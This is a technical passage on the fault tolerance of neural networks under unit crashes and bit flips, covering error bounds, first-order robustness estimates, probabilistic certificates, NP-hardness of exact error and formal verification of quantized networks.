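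These gaps concern changes at the input, which pass through every layer. A crash near the output passes through fewer matrices, so a norm product tends to overestimate its effect by less. The large overestimates occur for faults in the early layers of deep networks, where the norm product may be useless as a limit on the output error. The steepest measured slope is more realistic there, but measuring it requires sample inputs, and an input outside the sample could give a larger error.

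## Can these measures rank networks by robustness?

A bound that is far too high can still rank networks correctly if it overestimates all their errors by about the same factor. The most direct evidence comes from digit classifiers that El Mhamdi and colleagues tested for *Fatal Brain Damage* and its later version. The product of spectral norms ranked these networks better than chance, but a first-order estimate ranked them far more reliably. That estimate requires data, though, because it uses the units' outputs on particular inputs.

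### When a loose bound ranks well

Suppose two networks have true errors of 0.02 and 0.05. A method whose estimates are 1,000 times too high for both still ranks them correctly. But if its estimate is 3,000 times too high for the first and 1,000 times too high for the second, it gives 60 and 50, which is the wrong order. The accuracy of the ranking therefore depends on how much the overestimation factor varies between networks.

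Rank loss is the share of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the wrong order. A perfect ranking has a rank loss of 0%, and guessing gives 50% on average. A simple model shows how rank loss depends on the overestimate. Let s_e be the standard deviation, across networks, of the logarithm of the true error, and let s_u be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the overestimate. If the two logarithms are independent and normally distributed, then

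rank loss = arctan(s_u / s_e) / π

| s_u / s_e | Rank loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 10 | 47% |

Similar networks are the hardest to rank because s_e is small, so even modest variation in the overestimate can determine the order. The owner's three networks may be such a case, since they are equally accurate.

In practice, the size of the overestimate may depend on the error. In the 2017 dropout experiment, it was largest for the most robust networks, which narrows the gaps between their predicted errors. The order can even reverse when networks differ in depth. In the earlier random sigmoid networks, each extra layer raises the worst-case bound for a first-layer crash but lowers the typical error, so ranking by the bound wrongly makes the deeper network look more fragile. Rescaling ReLU units can also change the order under many of the bounds without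 changing what any network does.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test should compare networks that are equally accurate. If some are trained well and others badly, a measure that merely reflects the amount of training may seem to predict fault tolerance. The test should also include trivial measures, such as the number of layers, to show whether a more complicated formula predicts any better.

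A fair comparison of networks measures each network's error relative to the scale of its output. Suppose network A's output varies across inputs with a standard deviation of 10, and crashes cause an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. For network B, the two figures are 1 and 0.2. B has the smaller error, but that error is 20% of its output's normal variation, compared with 5% for A. For a classifier, it is natural to compare the error with the margin, because scaling all the outputs changes both by the same factor.

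A result from El Mhamdi and colleagues shows that absolute errors can be misleading. They consider an output that is a weighted sum with random weights averaging zero. If each unit crashes with probability p, the variance of the error is p times the variance of the output, however many units there are. With p = 1%, the standard deviation of the error is 10% of the output's. At the same p, two such networks differ in absolute error only because their outputs differ in scale.

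The ranking also has to be compared with measured fault tolerance. *Thales* (2022), a paper on faults in AI accelerators, defines a network's resilience on a given chip as its average accuracy over faults in every flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. Simulating the hardware in that much detail is infeasible, so common tools inject faults into the model instead. They flip a random bit of a random weight or activation, measure the accuracy, and average the results over many flips. The weights of VGG16 alone contain about 4.4 billion bits, at 32 bits per weight.

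Sampling can separate two networks only if the difference in their failure rates exceeds the sampling error. If random faults cause failures 2% of the time in one network and 2.5% in another, it takes about 7,000 injections into each for the difference to be twice its standard error. The injections also need to cover varied inputs. *TensorFI* (2020), a paper on a fault-injection tool, reports 10,000 injections for each application and fault setting, but on only 10 inputs per application. A ranking based on those inputs could change with another 10.

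The ranking may also depend on how the researcher injects the faults. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) compares faults in the model's numbers with faults in the processor's instructions. The choice of method changed the share of critical errors by up to a factor of three for some networks, but made no difference for ResNet18. If ResNet18 and one of those networks differ by less than a factor of three, the two methods could rank them in opposite orders.

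Most such measurements also assume one independent bit flip at a time. *TreeFI* (2026), which proposes a sampling method that accounts for the values in each layer, keeps this assumption because modelling multi-bit or correlated errors would require detailed hardware data. A ranking that agrees with these measurements holds for isolated bit flips but may not for crashes or clusters of faults.

### The first-order estimate

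The 2019 estimate uses the network's actual behaviour near a given input instead of the worst case. Let y_i be the value that unit i sends on this input, and let g_i be the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with y_i. A crash sets the unit's value to zero, a change of −y_i. If the output responds roughly in proportion, the crash changes the output by about −g_i y_i.

Now let ξ_i be 1 if unit i crashes and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up the effects of all the units in one layer gives

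change in output ≈ −Σ ξ_i g_i y_i

If each unit crashes independently with probability p, then ξ_i has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The mean and variance of the change are therefore

mean ≈ −p Σ g_i y_i

variance ≈ p(1 − p) Σ (g_i y_i)² ≈ p Σ (g_i y_i)²

The last step drops the factor 1 − p, which is close to 1 when p is small.

In the first example in this reference, three units with output weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 send 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The gradients are the output weights, so the products g_i y_i are 1.2, −0.8 and 0.2. If each unit crashes with probability 1%, the mean change is −0.01 × 0.6 = −0.006. The variance is 0.01 × (1.44 + 0.64 + 0.04) = 0.0212, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.15.

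On an input where all three units send 0.1, the products fall to 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05, and the standard deviation drops to 0.02. The weights are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only the weights can't give both answers. But *Fatal Brain Damage* describes its estimates as "each requiring only access to the network weights and topology". That is true of the norm product and the path bound, which need only a limit on the units' values apart from the weights and topology, but not of the first-order estimate.

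El Mhamdi and colleagues also write the estimate in terms of gradients with respect to the weights. For each unit, multiplying each outgoing weight by its gradient and adding the products gives g_i y_i. In the example, the first unit's weight is 2 and its gradient is 0.6, so the product is again 1.2. This form is convenient because training software already calculates weight gradients, but those gradients still depend on the input.

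The estimate avoids most of the looseness in the bounds. It uses each unit's actual value y_i and the actual slopes of the later activation functions. The gradient g_i sums the signed effects of all paths from unit i to the output, so opposing effects cancel. The variance adds the squares of the units' effects, which accounts for the partial cancellation between independent crashes. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change the estimate, because y_i and g_i change by reciprocal factors.

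For a classifier, an assessor can apply the same formula to the margin, which is the gap between the two highest outputs. If the margin on an input is 0.8 and the standard deviation of its change under faults is 0.1, the decision is eight standard deviations away from reversing. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of output scale. *Fatal Brain Damage* doesn't use this ratio, but it follows directly from the formula and is suited to assessing whether decisions survive faults.

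The products g_i y_i apply only to crashes. If a Byzantine fault shifts a unit's value by δ, the output changes by about g_i δ, whatever the unit was sending. A silent unit therefore has no effect when it crashes, but it may change the output a lot if it starts sending wrong values. A network with many silent units and large outgoing weights could rank high for robustness to crashes and low for robustness to Byzantine faults.

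### When the estimate is accurate

The estimate assumes that crashes are rare, that the layer is wide, and that the output responds smoothly to changes in the units' values.

The formula requires crashes to be rare because it adds up their separate effects. If two units both feed a third, losing both may do more or less damage than the sum of the two separate losses. *Fatal Brain Damage* assumes that the expected number of crashes in a layer is below one, in which case most damaged networks have lost only one unit.

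The layer must be wide so that each crash makes only a small change. Suppose one unit sends 1 to a sigmoid unit through a weight of 8, with no other inputs and no bias. The sigmoid is almost flat at 8, so the first-order estimate of how much a crash changes the output is only 0.003. The crash actually lowers the output from nearly 1 to 0.5, almost 200 times as much. If 100 units each send 1 through a weight of 0.08 instead, the input sum is still 8, but one crash reduces it only to 7.92. The estimate is then within about 4% of the true change.

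ReLU units can cause a similar failure because their slope changes abruptly at zero. If a unit's input sum is −0.5, its slope is 0, so the estimate leaves out everything that feeds into the unit. But if a crash removes an input of −1, the sum rises to 0.5 and the unit outputs 0.5 instead of 0. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that few ReLU units are close enough to zero for this to matter much.

Running the network once for each unit, with only that unit crashed, gives the exact effect of each single crash and avoids the last two problems. The measured changes replace −g_i y_i in the formulas for the mean and variance, which otherwise stay the same. The first-order estimate needs fewer runs, with only one forward and one backward pass for the whole network. Both methods still assume that crashes are rare.

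In the supplement to the later version, El Mhamdi and colleagues bound the error in the first-order variance. Ignoring constants that depend on the network's derivatives, the variance is of order p/n for a layer of n units, and the bound on the error is of order (p + 1/n)³. With 1,000 units, the error is less than 1% of the variance at p = 0.1%, but could be more than twice the variance at p = 5%. Adding units doesn't help at p = 5%, because the variance shrinks towards zero while the bound doesn't. They state that a tighter bound, of order p²/n + p/n², is possible and does shrink with n. With 1,000 units and p = 5%, it would be about 5% of the variance. They suggest several ways to derive this bound, but their attempt at one of them failed.

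The proof also requires a condition called the continuous limit. As the network gets wider, neighbouring units must compute increasingly similar functions, so that each unit affects the output less. The output's first derivatives with respect to the units should then shrink in proportion to 1/n and its second derivatives in proportion to 1/n².

In MNIST networks with a first hidden layer of between 50 and a few thousand sigmoid units, the derivatives shrank too slowly after ordinary training for the proof to apply, although the estimate may still be accurate for these networks. Adding a penalty that made neighbouring units similar produced the required rates but reduced accuracy from 98% to 90%. Networks trained on Boston house prices had the required properties without the penalty.

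### How well the estimates ranked trained networks

The networks in the Boston tests described earlier differed in their random starting weights. El Mhamdi and colleagues obtained the true mean and variance by crashing random combinations of units, enough times that repeating the measurement gave the same result. They then tested how well each measure ranked different inputs on a single network and different networks on a single input. As with predicting the error's size, only the first-order estimate and the exact evaluation of single crashes gave meaningful results, and the exact evaluation was always better.

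Only the second of these tests ranks networks, and it ranks them on one input at a time. An owner, though, wants to know which network is more robust on average over many inputs. Averaging could make the ranking easier by smoothing out errors in the estimate, or harder if the networks' true averages are closer together than their results on one input.

The MNIST test was closer to the owner's question. It used networks of about 100 sigmoid units, each trained at one of ten dropout rates between 0% and 6%, and was repeated ten times. In use, each unit had a 5% probability of crashing. The rank loss in this test is the share of network pairs in which a measure failed to rank the network with the higher dropout rate as more robust.

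| Measure | Rank loss against dropout rate |
|---|---|
| first-order variance | 3.6% |
| measured crash error | 5.6% |
| spectral product, mean | 24.8% |
| spectral product, variance | 31.7% |
| first-order mean | 40.8% |

The first-order variance did better than the measured crash error, which couldn't happen if the target were robustness itself. The target was the dropout rate, and more dropout doesn't always make a network more robust. The measurements also contain some random error.

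The table still limits how often each measure can disagree with the measured error. If all the figures cover the same pairs, the first-order variance and the measured error can order a pair differently only if at least one of them disagrees with the dropout rate, which happens for at most 3.6% + 5.6% = 9.2% of pairs. By the same reasoning, the better version of the spectral product must disagree with the measured error for at least 24.8% − 5.6% = 19.2% of pairs. The first-order variance therefore predicts measured robustness better in this test, even though the published comparison was with the dropout rate.

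It did well even though the test violated the assumption that crashes are rare. With 100 units and a crash probability of 5%, about five units fail at once. That is probably too many to estimate the size of the error accurately, but the ranking can still be right if the estimates are off by a similar factor for every network.

The first-order mean ranked the networks poorly, probably because positive and negative effects cancel in it. Training makes this cancellation worse. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that once gradient descent has converged, rare crashes cause no average change, to first order in p, in the training loss (the measure of error that training minimises). This holds for every fully trained network, robust or not, so the average first-order change in the loss can't be used to rank them. The mean change in the output doesn't have to be zero, but positive and negative effects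 can still cancel in it. The variance squares each effect before adding, so large effects count whatever their sign.

Ranking by dropout rate is also an easy task, because dropout trains a network to withstand this kind of fault. El Mhamdi and colleagues saw no further change above a rate of about 3% and used that rate as a threshold. If the rank losses cover only the lower rates, and the rates were evenly spaced, the comparison involved about five rates. It also left out pairs of networks trained with the same dropout rate. Those pairs would have been closer to the owner's problem, because neither network was deliberately trained to be more robust than the other.

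In a different experiment, El Mhamdi and colleagues trained networks with the first-order variance estimate as a penalty instead of using dropout, and these networks were about as resistant to crashes as dropout networks. This is some causal evidence that reducing the estimate makes a network more robust, at least on MNIST.

The evidence for larger networks is much thinner. For three image classifiers, El Mhamdi and colleagues compared the variance of the output error on one image, with a crash probability of 1% in every layer. Converted from the natural logarithms they published, the results are:

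| Network | Layers | Million weights | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 23 | 138 | 0.00009 |
| VGG19 | 26 | 144 | 0.0001 |
| MobileNet | 93 | 4 | 0.01 |

MobileNet's error was about 120 times that of VGG16. Ranking the three networks by number of layers or by average number of weights per layer gives the same order as ranking them by error, so the comparison can't show which property matters. The comparison also lists only one variance for each network, so it doesn't test a prediction against a measurement. The scale of the output may also explain part of the difference. These networks normally end with a function that turns the outputs into probabilities, and when a network is almost certain of its answer, that function hardly responds to small errors. If the comparison kept this function, a network that was very confident about the chosen image would have had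 a small error for that reason alone.

None of these rank losses involves the average-weight estimate, which the 2017 paper proposed for answering the owner's question. In the 2017 dropout experiment, the estimate correctly ranked the network without dropout as the least robust, but the networks compared apparently had only one hidden layer, the case in which its proof holds. A test on deeper networks of equal accuracy would be more informative.

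### What weights reveal about other properties

Researchers have had mixed success in predicting a network's accuracy from its weights. For *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks on four image collections. They trained a separate model to predict each network's accuracy from simple statistics of its weights. The predictions explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy, and the model could also rank networks by accuracy when they were trained on image collections it had not encountered.

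General formulas have done less well. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2020) used over 10,000 convolutional networks, trained to a similar training loss, to test more than 40 measures meant to predict how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. Many measures based on norms of the weights predicted this gap poorly, and some tended to rank the networks in reverse order. Measures of sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, were among the best. Measuring sharpness is close to injecting small weight faults, and it requires data.

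*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks without access to training or testing data* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2021) examined hundreds of published models. Norms correlated well with the reported accuracy of well-trained networks but often failed to distinguish them from badly trained ones. The distribution of each weight matrix's eigenvalues was more informative. Large matrices in well-trained networks tend to have many small eigenvalues and a few very large ones, and how quickly the distribution falls off indicates how well the network has trained.

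These results concern accuracy, so they don't show that weights can predict fault tolerance among equally accurate networks. If a measure predicts robustness only because more accurate networks tend to be more robust, it will fail when accuracy is equal. The mixed results for norms also suggest that a valid bound need not rank networks well. The spectral product gives an upper bound on a network's sensitivity, but its value may depend more on how training scaled the weights than on the actual sensitivity.

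A researcher could try the approach of Unterthiner and colleagues on faults by training many small networks, measuring each one's crash error by fault injection, and training a model to predict that error from the weights. At 50 microseconds per run, 10,000 injections into each of 1,000 networks would take less than ten minutes. The predictor would need no data from the network being assessed, but it would depend on the networks used to build it and might fail on a different architecture or task.

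### Can substitute inputs replace private data?

The first-order estimate needs inputs but no labels, so an assessor without the owner's data could try substitute inputs. For ranking, the resulting estimates only need to put the networks in the right order, even if the error estimated for each network is inaccurate.

Testing with random pixel values may rank networks in the wrong order. Suppose the real images are dark at the edges and bright in the centre, with an average brightness of 0.13 overall and 0.4 in the centre. Network A relies on a unit that outputs the average brightness of the whole image. Network B relies on a ReLU unit that outputs the difference in brightness between the centre and the edges. If both units have an output weight of 1, removing the unit changes the output by 0.13 in A and 0.4 in B on real images. Random pixels average 0.5 everywhere, so the change is 0.5 in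 A and almost nothing in B. Random pixels therefore make B look much more robust than A, although B is less robust on real images.

Some networks contain better information about their training data. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which shifts and scales each unit's input sum to a standard mean and variance during training. The network stores the average mean and variance of these sums over the training data for later use. An assessor can start with random images and adjust them by gradient descent until they produce similar means and variances in every layer. The resulting images may not look real, but they activate the units more realistically than noise does.

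For crashes in the last hidden layer, the assessor may not need any images. The gradient g_i is then simply the output weight w_i, so the average variance over all inputs is p Σ w_i² × (mean square of y_i). Batch normalisation gives each input sum a known mean and standard deviation over the training data. If the mean is 0, the standard deviation is γ_i, and the sums follow a bell curve, a ReLU unit's mean square output is γ_i²/2. The estimate becomes

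average variance ≈ p Σ w_i² γ_i² / 2

With 100 units, output weights of 0.1, γ_i = 1 and p = 1%, the formula gives a variance of 0.005, or a standard deviation of 0.07. It uses only numbers stored in the network. It doesn't extend directly to earlier layers, because their gradients depend on which later units are active on each input. The stored averages don't show which units are active together.

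Research on deliberate attacks offers some indirect evidence, because it shows that damaging faults can be found without the original data. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) shows that the weights alone can be enough to find a few bit flips that destroy the accuracy of many image classifiers. It also cites two methods from 2021 for choosing harmful flips using artificial samples or partial statistics of the data.

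Finding the most harmful faults in one network is a different task from ranking several networks by robustness. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, a few chosen bit flips could remove more than 99% of the accuracy of a wide range of vision networks. If nearly every network loses most of its accuracy under the worst faults, those faults don't show which network best tolerates random faults.

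The ranking experiments on MNIST and Boston house prices didn't compare rankings from real and artificial inputs, so they don't show whether artificial inputs can substitute for real ones. A researcher could easily test this on networks whose data is public by calculating each network's first-order variance on real images, on noise, and on images matched to the stored statistics, and then comparing the three rankings with measured crash errors.

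An easier option is for the owner of the three networks to run the first-order estimate on their own data and publish only the resulting numbers, not the images. This takes one forward and one backward pass per input for each output. An outside assessor needs substitutes only if they can't trust the owner to use the right networks and representative data.

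## Can such a bound certify a network?

An engineer who has to approve one network for a satellite needs a certificate rather than a ranking, because even the most robust of three networks may be too fragile. A valid upper bound calculated from the weights can provide a certificate for the output error, but not for accuracy, because the weights don't contain the correct answers.

### What an upper bound proves

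If a valid upper bound on the worst error is 0.10 and the limit is 0.15, the network tolerates the faults. If the bound is 0.40, the network may or may not tolerate them, because the true worst error could be 0.39 or 0.01.

A single bad example can prove that a network fails, because it gives a lower bound on the worst-case error. The engineer can search for one without real data, for instance by adjusting a made-up input within the declared range until a crash causes a large error. Suppose the search finds an error of 0.12 and the upper bound is 0.40. The network then meets a limit of 0.5 and fails a limit of 0.10, but whether it meets a limit of 0.15 is still unknown.

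El Mhamdi and colleagues overlook this asymmetry when they conclude that their MNIST network without dropout "cannot tolerate 3 crashes". An estimate above their limit doesn't establish that. For example, in a one-layer network whose output weights are all 0.06, the estimated error for three crashes with C = 1 is 3 × 0.06 = 0.18, which is above their limit of 0.15. But if the units send 0.2 on average, the true average error is at most 3 × 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.036, which is below the limit.

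Their opposite conclusion, that the networks trained with dropout do tolerate three crashes, is logically sound for the average error if C and the type of output meet the theorem's conditions. Because the claim is about the average error on real images, made-up inputs can't settle it, and disproving it would take measurements on real ones.

### Where the data comes back in

The 2017 theorems compare the bound with the error budget, ε − ε′, where ε′ is the intact network's error and can't be determined from the weights. In the worst-case theorem of El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, ε′ is the largest distance from the target function over all possible inputs, which no finite set of labelled examples can establish. In the average version, ε′ is an average over all possible pixel patterns, counted equally, although most are noise and have no correct label.

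If the owner cares about the average error over real images, a labelled test set is enough to bound the intact network's error, ε′. For 10,000 random test images and errors between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that the true average is at most 0.015 above the measured one. If the measured average is 0.08, ε′ is at most 0.095, and a requirement of 0.15 leaves 0.055 for the error that faults add. El Mhamdi and colleagues compare their estimate with the full 0.15, as if the intact network made no errors.

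Suppose B is an upper bound on the error that faults can cause in each of a classifier's outputs. Faults can then lower the highest output by at most B and raise any other by at most B. They therefore cannot change the classifier's decision if the margin between its two highest outputs exceeds 2B.

No certificate can cover a classifier's decisions on every possible input. If the network classifies one image as a 3 and another as an 8, gradually blending the first into the second must at some point produce an image on which two classes tie for the highest output. The margin there is 0, so a tiny error can change the decision. A certificate for decisions must therefore specify the inputs it covers. The table shows what the assessor needs besides the weights, biases and architecture.

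| Claim | Additional information |
|---|---|
| the output error stays below a limit | a declared input range |
| the decisions on certain inputs don't change | those inputs |
| the accuracy on a test set stays above a limit | the test inputs and their labels |
| the output stays within ε of the target function | a limit on ε′ |

In an invented example, a classifier labels 960 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the path bound gives an error of at most 0.3 in each output for every crashed unit.

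| Crashes | Margin required | Images with a larger margin | Correctly classified among these | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 820 | 815 | 81.5% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 540 | 539 | 53.9% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 210 | 210 | 21.0% |

After any single crash, at least 815 images keep their correct labels. The bound guarantees nothing about the 180 images with smaller margins, but they may keep their labels too, so the accuracy might well stay at 96%. As an estimate for new images of the same kind, the guaranteed 81.5% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points.

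The engineer can often improve the result by bounding the difference between two outputs directly. Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer sends a value of at most 1 and has weights of 0.5 and 0.4 to two classes. If it crashes, the outputs can change by up to 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9. But both outputs fall together, so the difference between them changes by at most 0.1. The difference between any two outputs is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, where each unit's weight is the difference between its weights to the two outputs. The path bound for this difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate bounds.

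The margin test can also be applied to a damaged network's output, and then it needs no stored data. If the damaged network's margin on an input exceeds 2B, the intact network would have made the same decision. A device in use could therefore flag any decision whose margin doesn't exceed 2B. This check is valid as long as no more units have crashed than B allows for, but it can't show whether the intact network's decision was correct.

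### A certificate with a small chance of failure

In their 2019 paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept a small probability that the error exceeds the limit. They call a network (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if the probability that crashes raise its loss by ε or more is at most δ. This probability is taken over both random inputs and random crashes. The condition doesn't limit the intact network's own error. Measuring the loss requires labels, but the same method works for the output error, which can be measured without them.

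The method starts from the mean and variance of the error, which the first-order estimate supplies. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often any random quantity X can be far from its mean:

P(|X − mean| ≥ t) ≤ variance / t²

Setting t to ε minus the mean gives the certificate

δ = variance / (ε − mean)²

This works only if the mean is below ε. An output error can be positive or negative, so its mean should be replaced by the mean's absolute value.

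The formula overestimates the probability of failure for the earlier network that averages 100 units. With a crash probability of 1%, this network loses 0.01 on average, with a variance of about 0.0001. For ε = 0.06, the formula gives a δ of 0.0001 / 0.05² = 4%, but the true probability of losing at least 0.06, which takes six or more crashes, is about 0.05%. For the network that relies on a single unit, the formula gives a δ of almost 4, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. The true probability of exceeding the limit is only 1%.

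Because the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, the averaging network would need about 400,000 units to bring δ down to 0.00001. El-Mhamdi and colleagues instead run several copies of the network and take the median of their outputs. The median can be wrong by ε or more only if at least half of the copies are. With 11 copies of the 100-unit network, that means at least six. If each copy is wrong by that much independently with a probability of at most 4%, the probability that six or more are is below 0.000002. This takes 1,100 units instead of 400,000, plus a circuit that computes the median and must not fail.

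The published formula for the number of copies is wrong, however. El-Mhamdi and colleagues require each copy to fail with a probability below 1/3, and they give (1/3)^(R/2) as an upper bound on the probability that the median of R copies fails. This is the probability that one particular half of the copies all fail, but 20 copies have 184,756 different halves. For 20 copies, the formula gives about 0.00002, but the actual probability can be as high as 0.09. Reducing the median's failure probability to 0.00001 with 20 copies requires each copy to fail with a probability of at most about 0.1. If each copy fails with a probability of 1/3, it requires roughly 150 copies.

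The mistake affects El-Mhamdi and colleagues' test on MNIST. They set ε to 0.009 and δ to 0.00001, and their algorithm returned 20 copies of a network with 500 units in its first hidden layer. The algorithm accepts a network once Chebyshev's inequality gives a value below 1/3, but 20 copies guarantee a δ of 0.00001 only if that value is about 1/10 or less. They also checked the result experimentally, but confirming a probability that small by testing alone takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

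Their record of the run also shows that changing a network so that the proof applies can make it more likely to fail. The first trained network already met the target in tests, but its neighbouring units weren't similar enough for the proof to apply. The algorithm therefore strengthened the penalty that makes them similar, and the measured failure probability rose. It fell again only after the algorithm added units.

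### What has to be true for the probabilistic certificate to be a proof

Chebyshev's inequality is exact, but the first-order mean and variance are approximations. A proof must bound their error, which depends on how sharply the output can bend as the units' values change. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write D₂ for a bound on the output's second derivatives, scaled by n² for a layer of n units. The mean can then be off by up to D₂(p + 1/n)². With 500 units and a crash probability p of 0.1%, this is 0.000009 × D₂. If D₂ were 1,000, the possible error in the mean would equal the whole limit of 0.009.

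El-Mhamdi and colleagues don't calculate D₂ for their trained networks. They argue that it should be small because other researchers have measured small second derivatives and because the algorithm makes neighbouring units similar. They also say the argument could fail if one part of a network applies a steep transformation that the next part reverses. The network as a whole would then look smooth while its hidden layers remained very sensitive.

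For sigmoid networks, an assessor could close this gap using only the weights. A sigmoid's second derivative never exceeds 0.097 in absolute value. If one hidden layer follows the layer with the crashes, the output's second derivative with respect to the values of units i and k is at most

0.097 × Σ |v_j| |w_ji| |w_jk|

The sum is over the units j of the later layer, where v_j is unit j's output weight and w_ji is the weight from unit i to unit j. Like the path bound, this bound could be far too high, but it would be valid.

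The expansion fails for ReLU, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at an input of 0, so it has no finite second derivative there. In the earlier example of an inactive ReLU unit that a crash switches on, the first-order mean and variance are both 0, so Chebyshev's inequality gives δ = 0 for every limit. But the crash happens with probability p and changes the unit's output by 0.5, so the method would have certified a false bound.

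Smooth functions can cause the same problem. In the supplement's example, a unit computes (x − α)². At x = α its slope is 0, so the first-order estimate is 0, but a crash that sets x to 0 changes the output by α². Adding unused units to the layer doesn't help.

The proof must also exclude rare events in which crashes remove a large share of the layer's weights, because the approximation may fail in those cases. The supplement adds the probability of such an event to δ, but the main article omits it. In a layer of 500 equally weighted units that each crash with a probability of 1%, the chance of losing at least 5% of the weight is at most about 10⁻⁹. The chance can be much higher if a few units carry most of the weight.

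Random inputs cause a further difficulty because all the copies receive the same input. Suppose each copy fails with 90% probability on 1% of inputs and never on the others. A single copy then fails 0.9% of the time. The median of 20 copies fails on nearly all of that 1%, so it fails almost 1% of the time, slightly more often than a single copy. According to the supplement, the median also works for random inputs, but this is true only if the failure probability is low on each input separately. The problem doesn't arise for a single fixed input, which is the case the algorithm handles.

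A cruder certificate avoids all these difficulties. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the expected absolute error is at most the crash probability times the path bound for the whole layer. Markov's inequality, P(|X| ≥ ε) ≤ E|X| / ε, turns this into a failure probability:

δ = p × (path bound for the loss of the whole layer) / ε

For the 100-unit averaging network, the path bound is 1, so δ is 0.01 × 1 / 0.06 ≈ 17%. This is weaker than the 4% from Chebyshev's inequality, but it holds for ReLU and for every input in the declared range. The median therefore works for random inputs too, and 31 copies, or 3,100 units, reduce the failure probability below 0.00001. This certificate requires only the weights, the input range and the crash probability.

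### Why exact answers are hard to compute

Loose bounds would be unnecessary if we could calculate the error exactly, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that even approximating the expected error to within a constant is NP-hard. Their proof turns subset sum, a known hard problem, into a question about crashes.

Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some non-empty subset of a list of integers adds up to 0. For 3, −5, 2 and 8, the answer is yes, because 3 − 5 + 2 = 0. A small network can take these numbers as inputs and output 1 if their sum is 0, and 0 otherwise. One unit outputs 1 if the sum is at least 0, another outputs 1 if it is at most 0, and a third outputs 1 only if both of the others do.

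A crashed input counts as 0, so every combination of crashes leaves a different subset. The full list sums to 8, so the intact output is 0. The error is therefore 1 if the surviving numbers sum to 0, and 0 otherwise. If each input crashes with probability 1/2, all 16 combinations are equally likely. Two of them leave a sum of 0, one where only the 8 crashes and one where all four inputs crash. The expected error is thus 2/16, whereas a list with no solution would give 1/16. Anyone who could calculate the expected error quickly could therefore also solve subset sum quickly.

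The published proof needs two small repairs. It omits the combination in which every input crashes, so it compares the expected error with 0 instead of the probability of that combination. The first two units in its network also have no bias, so both output 1/2 when the sum is exactly 0, and the third unit doesn't respond. Giving each a bias of 1/2 corrects this, and the conclusion still holds.

This result is consistent with the earlier point that random sampling estimates the average error well, because the proof uses networks with enormously scaled outputs. With 100 numbers, a solution might raise the expected error by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so the proof multiplies the output by an enormous factor to make the difference larger than the permitted tolerance. Sampling fails on such a network because nearly every run gives an error of 0 and an extremely rare one gives a huge error. If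 the error always lies between 0 and 1, about 18,000 random crash combinations are enough to estimate its average on one input to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the network is. NP-hardness therefore doesn't prevent us from estimating the average error of an ordinary classifier.

Computational hardness is an obstacle to worst-case certificates. Suppose that any number of inputs in the same network may crash, but not all of them. The output can then change only if the list has a solution. A fast method that correctly decided, for every network, whether some combination of crashes changes the output would therefore solve subset sum. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Without one, a certifier must either leave some networks undecided or be slow on some of them.

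### Verifying a network against flipped bits

Formal verification combines the two approaches, using fast bounds where they are enough and an exact search elsewhere. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to attacks that flip bits in a network's stored weights and biases. Its tool, BFAVerifier, either proves that no permitted attack can change the network's decision for any input in a given region, or identifies the vulnerable parameters.

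The tool handles quantized networks, which store each parameter as a small integer. With 8 bits, the integers run from −128 to 127, and each layer has a step size equal to its largest absolute parameter divided by 127. Flipping the sign bit changes the integer by 128, so 85 becomes −43, for example. Every weight in the layer, even one that was 0, can therefore change by slightly more than the layer's largest absolute parameter, so the 2017 formula's use of the largest weight isn't pessimistic for this fault.

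Zhang and colleagues illustrate the attack with a 4-bit network that has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs. On the input (1, 1), the hidden units output 0 and 1, and the network's outputs are 0 and −0.14, so it predicts the first class. The weight from the second hidden unit to the second output is stored as −1, which represents −1/7. Flipping one of its four bits changes the stored value to −2, −3, −5 or 7. The three negative values lower the second output further, so the prediction stays the same. The value 7 represents a weight of 1, which raises the second output to 1 and changes the prediction to the second class.

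BFAVerifier replaces the attacked parameter with an interval that covers all its possible values. It then bounds the outputs over the whole input region, using linear expressions that are more precise than plain interval arithmetic. If these bounds show that the chosen class always has the highest output, the attack can't succeed. In the example, the stored value can lie between −5 and 7, so the second output can lie between −0.71 and 1, and the proof fails.

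Much of such an interval consists of values that no single flip produces, so the tool can split it into smaller intervals. For stored values from −5 to −1, the second output is at most −0.14, which proves that flips to these values are harmless. Only the flip to 7 still has to be checked.

If the limits are still inconclusive, BFAVerifier translates the question into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables can represent whether a ReLU unit is active or a bit has flipped. A standard solver then finds either a proof or a successful attack. The method is complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time, but that time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

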